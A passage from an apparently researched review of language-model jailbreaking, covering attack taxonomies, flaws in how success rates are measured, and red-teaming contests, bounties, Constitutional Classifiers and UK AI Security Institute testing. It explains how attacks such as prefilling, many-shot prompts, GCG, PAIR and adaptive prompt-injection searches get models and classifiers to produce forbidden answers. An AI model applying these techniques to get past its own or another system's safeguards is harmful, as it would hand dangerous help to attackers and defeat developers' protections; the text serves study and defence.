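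The schemes disagree most about many-shot jailbreaking. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute it to competing objectives, while Zhou and colleagues give it three labels, including the one closest to mismatched generalisation. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, training on many-shot prompts left α much the same, which suggests that the weakness is more than a gap in the coverage of safety training. But disguising the format, for example by swapping the user and assistant labels, seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered the new format. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation may therefore both contribute.

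GCG is also hard to classify. It searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply agreeably, which is also the aim of prefix injection. Wei and colleagues explained prefix injection by competing objectives, and Russinovich and colleagues describe GCG as building on that idea. Peláez-González and colleagues instead emphasise that a few odd tokens change the response. These descriptions are compatible, since the first concerns what the string achieves and the second how it does so. It is harder to defend putting PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under lack of robustness, because TAP differs from PAIR mainly in branching and pruning.

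Zhou and colleagues' scheme classes all four attacks as implicit patterns and as exploiting weaknesses from both training and generation. The division by phase is meant to show developers when to intervene, but it doesn't distinguish between these four attacks. The label "implicit pattern" also seems odd for GCG, whose strings hardly resemble a human habit. Neither Crescendo nor Best-of-N is among the 43 methods.

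An attack's label is a poor guide to how well it works. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the open models, attacks that use an attacker model seemed to work better than other types, but the order reversed when the researchers left out GPTFuzzer. They also caution that an attack's label doesn't prove why it succeeded.

Each scheme is useful for a different decision. Classifying attacks by the access they require helps a company decide whether to show customers token probabilities, because it identifies the attacks that depend on them. Classifying them by how attackers find prompts helps estimate how soon a replacement will appear after a patch, since a program can start a new search within minutes. Rhetorical families are the easiest to apply to transcripts, and Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether theirs helped GPT-5 detect jailbreaks,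 but they are of little use for attacks that contain no rhetoric.

The schemes based on failures and training gaps are the most useful for designing a defence, if their diagnosis is right. Zhou and colleagues recommend safety training in more languages to counter out-of-distribution attacks, splitting up long inputs to counter attention dilution, and checks during generation to counter prefix dependency. Applying the supposed remedy and measuring whether the weakness disappears, as Anil and colleagues did, is a better test of a diagnosis than agreement among surveys.

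### Prefilled answers, fine-tuning and edited weights

Some attacks, such as prefilling, are borderline cases of jailbreaks. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In the guessing game, the player would ask for the answer and start the bot's reply with "The secret word is". This works for the same reason as prefix injection, but the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to write the opening.

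Prefilling is a jailbreak in the narrower sense. The model receives the prefilled words as part of one sequence of tokens, so they belong to P in Chao and colleagues' formula, and the weights stay the same. A many-shot prompt similarly supplies earlier replies. Prefilling requires an interface that lets customers write in the assistant's turn, which a company can choose not to offer. Peláez-González and colleagues file prefilling under mismatched generalisation, in a subcategory for attacks on the output. Their scheme puts prefilling and GCG under different headings, although both aim to make the reply start agreeably. Zhou and colleagues' prefix dependency describes what the two have in common.

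The same subcategory includes attacks that change only the sampling settings, such as how many of the most likely tokens the software may choose from. These attacks leave the prompt and the weights unchanged, but LLM(P) in the formula covers the whole process that produces a response, so an attacker who changes the settings is modifying the target rather than searching for a prompt. Best-of-N with fixed settings doesn't have this problem.

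Like MITRE, Hong and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training) and direct edits to a model's weights as jailbreaks. They list both as white-box attacks, along with disabling safety mechanisms and planting hidden triggers. But they describe such attacks as a different threat from prompting, rather than a stronger version of it, and leave lasting changes to the model out of their experiments.

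There are good reasons to keep them separate. An altered model stays altered for every later request, may lose some of its useful abilities, and may answer a plainly stated request without any jailbreak prompt. In that case, its attack success rate measures the alteration. Fine-tuning through a company's own service is an intermediate case. The customer changes the model's behaviour, but the company still holds the weights, so it can inspect the training examples and test the result before anyone uses the model.

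## How success is measured, from 2024

Early researchers mostly chose their own goals, judges and numbers of attempts, so a reported success rate of 90 per cent could mean quite different things in two papers. Since 2024, shared benchmarks have standardised some of these choices. They have also shown that many reported successes would have been useless to an attacker.

### Repetitive goals and keyword judges

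AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, was a popular early list of goals. A language model wrote its 520 requests, many of which are near-duplicates. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, so a jailbreak that worked only on that topic would score almost 5 per cent. Some researchers now use a subset of 50 that Chao and colleagues picked to remove the repetition.

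Other lists included requests that no model could answer or that a model had no need to refuse. One of Shen and colleagues' questions was whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms", but it gave no symptoms. Another list included a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model has presumably never seen. A third included a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it without a jailbreak.

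Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tried to build a better set of questions, with 160 in 16 categories drawn from five companies' policies. Two people checked every question, yet Llama 3 answered 39 per cent of them with no attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread the ten questions about political activities and found only one where an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule. A high success rate on such questions is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

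Many early papers also treated any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was empty or wrong. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43 per cent success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the replies were mostly uninformative or incoherent. One published example had seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full replies they obtained contained nothing usable.

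In October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues) measured the effect on three small open models. Translating requests into rare languages succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when keyword search scored the replies, and 2.7 per cent when a language model judged how useful they were. Vicuna, one of the three models, had just translated the request back into English in 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers checked.

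Keyword judges can also fail for trivial reasons. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that their list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, while two of the models they tested used curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 responses counted as successes were refusals. The keyword judge made Llama 3.1 8B appear far easier to attack than Llama 3 8B, with success rates of 40.8 and 16.8 per cent. When another model judged the content, the rates were 18.4 and 17.2 per cent.

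### Three shared benchmarks

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT all appeared in 2024, and each standardised part of the test. HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours and covers 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, according to Niloy and Rahaman. Its judge is a version of Llama 2 trained for the purpose. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the number of tokens each target model writes, because they had found that success rates fell as replies got longer.

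Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that fixing the length of replies solves the problem. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless, so they suspect that the judge makes different mistakes on longer replies. If so, a fixed length makes the scores more comparable without making them correct.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful goals and harmless counterparts that help to reveal when a defence blocks a whole topic. Chao and colleagues also specify whether each attack is black-box, white-box or a transfer attack, so that readers don't mistake access to the model's weights for a cleverer attack.

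StrongREJECT has 313 requests that all the major companies' policies forbid, in six categories such as disinformation and non-violent crime. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. Researchers can therefore check the responses and publish them without spreading dangerous knowledge. The benchmark includes a judge but does not specify the attacker's budget.

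Budgets are the hardest part to standardise because attacks use different resources. A step in TAP is a query to the target, while a step in GCG is a round of optimisation with hundreds of trial strings. Chu and colleagues allowed 50 changes to the prompt for most automated methods and 500 steps for GCG, which is a reasonable compromise, though the two limits are not exactly equivalent. A fixed template, such as a request in Base64, has no steps. Testers can instead compare how much time or money each attack takes.

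### StrongREJECT's scoring rule

StrongREJECT's judge is a language model that reads the forbidden request and the response. It decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then marks how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both marks to run from 0 to 1, the score is their average, or 0 for a refusal:

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-1}{4}+\frac{c-1}{4}\right) = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

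Suppose a cookery bot must not give out recipes for marmalade. A complete and plausible recipe gets 5 for both specificity and conviction, and scores 1. A reply that only suggests boiling fruit with sugar might get 2 for specificity and 3 for conviction, which gives (2 + 3 − 2)/8, or 0.375. "Gladly! Marmalade is delicious" scores 0 because the judge is instructed to treat a reply with no help in it as a refusal. A keyword judge would count all three as successes.

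To test the rule, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreaks and four models, and used the median rating for each response. The table compares several judges with these people, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, 1 means the judge ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as the people, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
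|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's judge instructions | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT's rule, applied by GPT-4o mini | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT's small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

Keyword search exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked and tended to rank the worse ones above the better ones. HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so StrongREJECT's exact formula probably matters less than having a judge that checks whether the response fulfils the request.

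Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, and most scored well below the results reported in the papers that introduced them. PAIR and the persuasion method from Zeng's team were the most effective. An attacker who used the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o. Taking the highest of so many scores inflates the average, because it also selects scores that the judge mistakenly set too high, but the models were clearly still vulnerable.

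The scores were low partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues applied the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models also tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on 171 ordinary multiple-choice questions.

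### The jailbreak tax

A judge that scores answers on how convincing they are may miss mistakes. It could give a high score to a marmalade recipe with half the necessary sugar. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by using questions with known answers, including 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity.

Models normally answer mathematics questions, so the researchers first had to make them refuse. They tried three ways:

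- They forbade the topic in the system prompt, which the attacks could not remove.
- They trained the model further on examples of refusals.
- They had GPT-4o reword the problems to involve bombs or drugs, which triggered the safety training that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had.

The rewording itself might have made the problems harder. To control for this, the researchers wrote another version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if the target model solved that version.

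They then ran eight attacks. Two were baselines that undid the restriction directly, by adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt or by fine-tuning. The others were many-shot jailbreaking, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. If the unrestricted model answers a share B of the questions correctly, and a share J of the answers obtained by an attack are correct, the jailbreak tax is

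$$\text{tax} = \frac{B-J}{B}$$

Refusals don't count towards J, so an attack can fail often and still have a low tax.

PAIR caused the largest loss, on the school problems. When Llama 3.1 70B's system prompt forbade the topic, the tax was about 91 per cent. The unrestricted model got 93.9 per cent of these problems right, so only about 8 per cent of the answers that PAIR obtained were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking and both baselines preserved most of the model's ability, so the restriction had not destroyed it. But many-shot prompts got past the restriction on fewer than 20 per cent of the biosecurity questions.

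On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP obtained answers to more than 99 per cent of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent. Across the experiments, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between the loss of accuracy and an attack's success rate. The loss was not reliably smaller for larger models or easier problems.

PAIR was therefore among the best attacks by StrongREJECT's measure and the worst by this one. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An attacker model can rewrite a request for a misleading article as a story without losing much, whereas a mathematics problem becomes unsolvable if one number is missing. However, Nikolić and colleagues included a version of PAIR that told the attacker model not to change the question itself.

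A loss of 91 per cent on school mathematics does not show how much capability a criminal would lose by using a jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues note that AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with tools, found little loss, although it tested only one jailbreak. The target models all date from 2024. The main lesson is that a jailbreak with a success rate near 100 per cent may give an attacker a large gain in capability or almost none.

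### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

When each attempt independently has the same 2 per cent chance of success (p), the chance that at least one succeeds (P) is 2 per cent for one attempt, 18.3 per cent for ten and 86.7 per cent for 100.

Real attempts rarely meet these conditions. A 2 per cent average over 100 goals could mean that attacks succeed every time on two goals and never on the other 98, in which case making 100 attempts at each goal would still give a success rate of 2 per cent. Attackers also learn from failure. PAIR, for example, revises its prompt after each refusal, so each attempt depends on the last and the probability of success changes.

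Sending the same request again in a new conversation comes closest to making independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests 100 times, using their software's default temperature. A single attempt at each request had produced no successes according to any judge. After 100 attempts, keyword search found at least one success for every request. A Qwen3 model applying StrongREJECT's rule found at least one for 50 per cent of the requests, and an informal reading by one of the researchers found at least one for about 42 per cent. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, even if the user only repeats the request.

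### Comparisons of different things

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are between quantities that measure different things. They liken this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A larger sample wouldn't make the two figures comparable, because they cover different lengths of time.

Their main example is a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. The paper reported a success rate of 89 per cent on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 per cent for GCG. But Generation Exploitation used 49 settings and drew eight responses from each, so it had 392 chances at each goal, while GCG had one. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 per cent of the time.

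Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses from each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20 per cent, except at the highest temperatures. Raising the temperature made many goals less likely to succeed, but gave others a small chance where they had almost none before. The settings mattered mainly because repeated sampling turned those small chances into probable successes.

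Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined the 2024 version of Chu and colleagues' study, which gave most attacks about 50 attempts but submitted the plain questions only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain questions succeeded 31 per cent of the time, and the best attack, Andriushchenko's combination of random search and a template, succeeded 88 per cent of the time. When they sent the plain questions 50 times at a high temperature, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. A new attack should therefore have to beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts. Best-of-N, which also varies the prompt, would be a harder test. The results don't prove that Andriushchenko's attack was nearly useless, because the judges weren't identical and high temperatures can produce incoherent text that a judge may misclassify.

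The number of responses allowed per goal can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 per cent of goals with up to 25 responses per goal, while DeepInception, a science-fiction template, succeeded on 32 per cent with one. When both had at most five, the rewriting attack fell to 16 per cent and DeepInception rose to 66. The rewriting attack also used only one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses was not the only change.

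### How the judge's errors distort a rate

Equal budgets don't help if the judge is wrong in different ways about different responses. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

$$R = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

If 1 per cent of responses succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90 per cent of successes but mislabels 5 per cent of failures as successes, the measured success rate will be 0.9 + 4.95 = 5.85 per cent. That is nearly six times the true rate, and about 85 per cent of the responses counted as successes will be failures.

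Repeated attempts compound a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of failed attempts, independently, and a goal counts as achieved if any of 50 attempts passes. An attack that never works would then have a reported success rate of 39.5 per cent. A judge that seems accurate on single responses may therefore be unsuitable for picking the best of many.

A judge can also make one model look less safe than another, even if it is equally accurate on both, because it makes different kinds of errors on each. Suppose attacks succeed 50 per cent of the time on two models, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, it counts 76 per cent of successful attacks and 16 per cent of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it counts 90 per cent of successful attacks and 30 per cent of failed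 ones as successes, so the reported rate is 60 per cent.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a real reversal in Andriushchenko's results. With a rule-based judge, his attack succeeded on 24 per cent of goals with Claude Haiku and 40 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a GPT judge, the figures were 64 and 36 per cent. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and attack. With reliable estimates of t and f, a researcher can correct the reported rate:

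$$\alpha = \frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

Judging responses with a model instead of a keyword search doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences, which gave success rates that were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the Qwen3 judge's. The table gives average success rates across their three target models.

| Attack | Keyword search | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's rule |
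|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting. The same model had written the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR, which may have affected its verdicts.

### AILuminate and the resilience gap

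MLCommons, an organisation that develops industry-standard tests for AI, measures how much less safe a model's responses become under attack. Its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark compares the share of safe responses to plain requests with the share when the requests use attacks such as role play or encoding. The difference is called the resilience gap. If 80 per cent of a model's responses are safe normally and 60 per cent are safe under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points.

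Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a draft, used 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons reports that all 39 text models scored lower under attack than without it. The safety score fell by 19.81 per cent on average, and 35 of the models dropped to a lower grade.

The resilience gap avoids crediting an attack with answers the model would have given to plain requests. But a model that is already unsafe can't get much worse, so a small gap is reassuring only if the starting score is high.

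The judge also made errors, labelling 17.1 per cent of unsafe responses safe and 29.7 per cent of safe responses unsafe. If those rates were the same with and without attacks, the model in the example would appear to score about 60 and 49 per cent, and its measured gap would be 11 points instead of 20. The judge's errors could create a gap where none existed only if its error rates differed on attacked responses, as has happened with other judges.

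MLCommons considers these error rates too high for high-stakes decisions. The draft covered only single-turn conversations in English, and the models in the results are anonymous. MLCommons planned to release a version with a more accurate judge in early 2026.

### Using older success rates

Some older results don't depend on a precise success rate. One response that a person has confirmed fulfils a forbidden goal is enough to show that the safeguard can fail, however many attempts it took to get. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming that looks for such examples.

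Comparisons within one paper can also remain informative. GCG had a large lead over AutoPrompt on Llama 2 when both were tested with the same requests and criterion. That is still good evidence that GCG was better at preventing refusals, but weak evidence of how many answers were useful.

A low success rate can also be informative. PAIR made many attempts on Claude 2.1 and never succeeded, so it was clearly weak against that model, though another attack might have worked. A zero is less reliable when successes are counted by keyword search. On one set of persuasion prompts, keyword search found no successes on any model, while another judge found rates as high as 43 per cent, even on GPT models.

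Researchers who saved all responses can rescore them with a better judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, and without detailed records nobody can correct the figures.

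## Contests, bounties and government testing, 2023 to 2026

A benchmark tests a model against goals and attacks that somebody has already written down. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know what a determined person could make it do in a few days, using any method. From 2023, companies brought in outside experts to find out. Conferences and start-ups ran contests, some companies offered cash for jailbreaks, and the British government set up its own team to attack models.

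### Experts and crowds in 2023

OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before it released the model in March 2023. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares this exercise with five others: Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, DeepMind's testing of Gopher, Anthropic's testing of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and an August 2023 contest at DEF CON, a leading hackers' conference. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls the DEF CON contest the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever.

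GPT-4's testers and the DEF CON crowd worked under different conditions. Experts in subjects such as national security, law or medicine usually had few limits on time, and companies sometimes gave them a version of the model without its safeguards. OpenAI also used the results of early rounds to decide what to examine next. At DEF CON, as in HackAPrompt, participants had limited time and could only send the model text. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds under these limits concentrated on failures that were easy to produce, so harder kinds of attack might go untested. A crowd can still show how often ordinary people encounter a problem, which a dozen specialists can't.

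### No agreed aims or reporting

By the time of the DEF CON contest, governments had begun to rely on red teaming. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, mentioned it eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition leaves out most of what a regulator would need to know, such as which flaws to look for, who should take part and with what resources, and what the developer must do with the results.

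The six exercises also varied in practice. Some had a narrow aim, such as finding risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some had a single round and others had several. Organisers published examples of the testers' findings from only three exercises, and a full set of attacks from only one, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study. They usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what the experts cost. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them.

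They did not think the practice was useless, and they acknowledged that companies may have done more in private than they disclosed. They proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test, such as which exact version of the model is being tested, how much time and computing power the attackers have, what counts as success and who will see the report.

The benchmarks of 2024 made some of this more standard by giving researchers common goals and judges. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published on behalf of the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, proposed a "minimal standard" for safeguards. A model fails it if readily available jailbreak techniques can reliably get usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Passing it doesn't certify that a model is secure.

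Red teaming by people is harder to standardise. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published in 2025, said many questions about how to conduct it were still open. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argued the same year that testers focused too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, companies can usually fix jailbreaks once they learn of them, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them.

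### What classifiers changed

In 2023, attackers mostly had to get a model to comply. Once companies added safeguard classifiers, attackers had to get past those too. In the guessing game, the developer could add an output classifier that detects when a reply is about to give away the answer. The bot would still start writing the breakfast rhyme the player requested, but the classifier would cut it off before "marmalade" appears.

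*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop language models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model generate many harmless and harmful examples from this list, then varied them by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on the results, one for inputs and one for outputs.

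The output classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete, because users expect to read a chatbot's answer as it appears. Let t₁, …, t_T be the tokens of a training reply and let y be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{T'})\big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes more confident of the wrong answer. The sum applies it after every token, so the classifier learns to predict from the start of a reply whether the full reply will be harmful. The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of that term. In use, the software stops the reply as soon as the classifier's estimate of harm passes a threshold.

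Classifiers also changed what counted as a success. A company can train one to guard a few dangerous subjects, so making the model swear or write an insult doesn't test that protection. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expert knowledge would need detailed and correct answers to nearly every question in a long technical process, and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. They therefore define a universal jailbreak as an approach that reliably gets highly detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a particular domain. This definition covers fewer subjects than one that requires a technique to work on every kind of forbidden goal, but it requires much better answers.

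### The bounty for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering a bounty through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers Anthropic made from the same model. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, which Sharma and colleagues defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

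The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the trial, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated this from usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own reports of their hours, which may have been too high. Summaries of the trial usually give the figure as more than 3,000 hours.

Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. To score the answers, Anthropic put the same questions to a model without safety training and listed the information that its replies usually contained. A language model then checked how much of this information each participant's answers included. A question counted towards the prize if the participant's answer scored at least half the average for the model without safety training. The payment rose with the number of questions answered, to a maximum of $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid out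 $95,000 in total.

The rules helped the attackers in some ways. Anthropic told them how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. A criminal without training would have nobody to tell them which answers were good.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the unrestricted model's level of detail. Nine contained answers to more than six at that level. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report contained more than five, and no participant got more than six across all their reports. One apparent complete success depended on a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

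Most of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the scoring more than in the safeguards, so Sharma and colleagues suspected that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal techniques such as many-shot jailbreaking. More than 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten questions, and only four answered the hardest.

To connect the results to capability gain, the researchers imagined a process of N steps in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers to every step is then

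$$0.6^{N}$$

or about 0.6 per cent for ten steps. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which the range from four reports to more than 30 contradicts. An attacker might also need help with only a few of the steps. The researchers offer their model, which also allows for partial answers, as an illustration.

### The cost of safety and the public demonstration

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat website, so no company could have sold it. Anthropic had made the classifiers strict to find out whether a robust defence was possible.

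Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version to guard against questions about chemical weapons. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. But nobody in the bounty programme had attacked this version. The thousands of hours of human testing mentioned in the paper's title were spent on an earlier system, which did not have the low refusal rate.

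In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic put a model with the classifiers on a website for about a week and challenged visitors to get answers to eight questions. It reported that four people succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier participants had not found one, but a larger or different group can find what a selected group missed.

Outside testers have continued to attack the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient successor that also uses probes to read a model's internal activations. HackerOne supported its human red teaming, and FAR.AI and the British and American governments' AI institutes tested various versions.

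### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Most new defences are never tested by paid human attackers. Their inventors usually test them on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a standard program such as GCG that isn't adapted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how misleading these tests can be. They adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, and most of the defences failed.

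The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they adapted the attack method that seemed most likely to work. They used gradient searches, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, and genetic searches in which a language model rewrote the prompts. They also held a contest with more than 500 people.

Two of the defences try to stop prompt injection by making the user's request more prominent. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard test had success rates as low as 1 per cent, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. A third defence uses a protective system prompt that its inventors had optimised against known jailbreaks.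 An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning defeated it 98 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successes by hand, so judging errors are unlikely to explain them.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a defence on fixed attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. They consider the testing of defences for language models even worse than it was for image recognition a decade earlier. They also found that human attackers still did better than automated ones. In the study's direct comparison, contestants succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks in none.

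The attackers in the study had ample computing power because the aim was to learn whether a defence could fail at all, regardless of the effort required. For a company, the effort also matters, because a safeguard that takes a week of skilled work to break is better than one that takes ten minutes, even if both eventually fail.

### Hours to a jailbreak

The longest series of measurements of this effort comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023. The institute poses as an attacker, usually with the developer's cooperation, and gives the developer its findings. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

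The table shows how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in four comparisons. The report doesn't name the models.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
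| A model with open weights and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first and best-known comparison, an expert attacking the older model needed only to find and apply a publicly known weakness, which worked on 98 per cent of requests. The newer model required a new and complex attack, which worked on 89 per cent. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called the change between model generations a roughly 40-fold improvement.

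That description is fair to those two models but too generous to the field as a whole. In the other rows, a recent model from another company took half an hour to jailbreak, and a well-defended model could fail within minutes on a subject its developer had protected less. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, called the time needed "a pretty rough metric" in a talk that December. The time depends on who is attacking and what they already know. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) added that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved. If so, the times understate how much the best defences had improved, because the later models faced better attackers.

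The institute found little evidence that models become harder to break just by becoming more capable. It used results from a public contest it had run with Gray Swan, an AI security company, to compare models' resistance to attack with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies noted that more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but the effect was tiny compared with the differences in the table. This is indirect evidence about universal jailbreaks, because the contest measured attacks on AI agents and GPQA is only one test of ability. The institute attributes most of the improvement to the money and work that companies put into safeguards, including classifiers.

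In May 2026 the institute's red team could still get past chatbots' safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This figure is hard to compare with the seven hours of the earlier test, because that test concerned biology and the article doesn't define success. The article also describes experts using a program to send another chatbot thousands of prompts until it answered a question it had refused. In February 2026 the institute had published an automated attack that searches for jailbreaks by querying its target repeatedly.

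The institute has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, and is much larger than its American counterpart. It can't order a company to fix anything. It keeps much of its research private, so outsiders have to take many of its results on trust, including the identity of the models in the table. The institute argues that safeguards that eventually fail are still worthwhile on the most capable models, because they delay when criminals can cheaply use a new ability and give governments and companies time to prepare.

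### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

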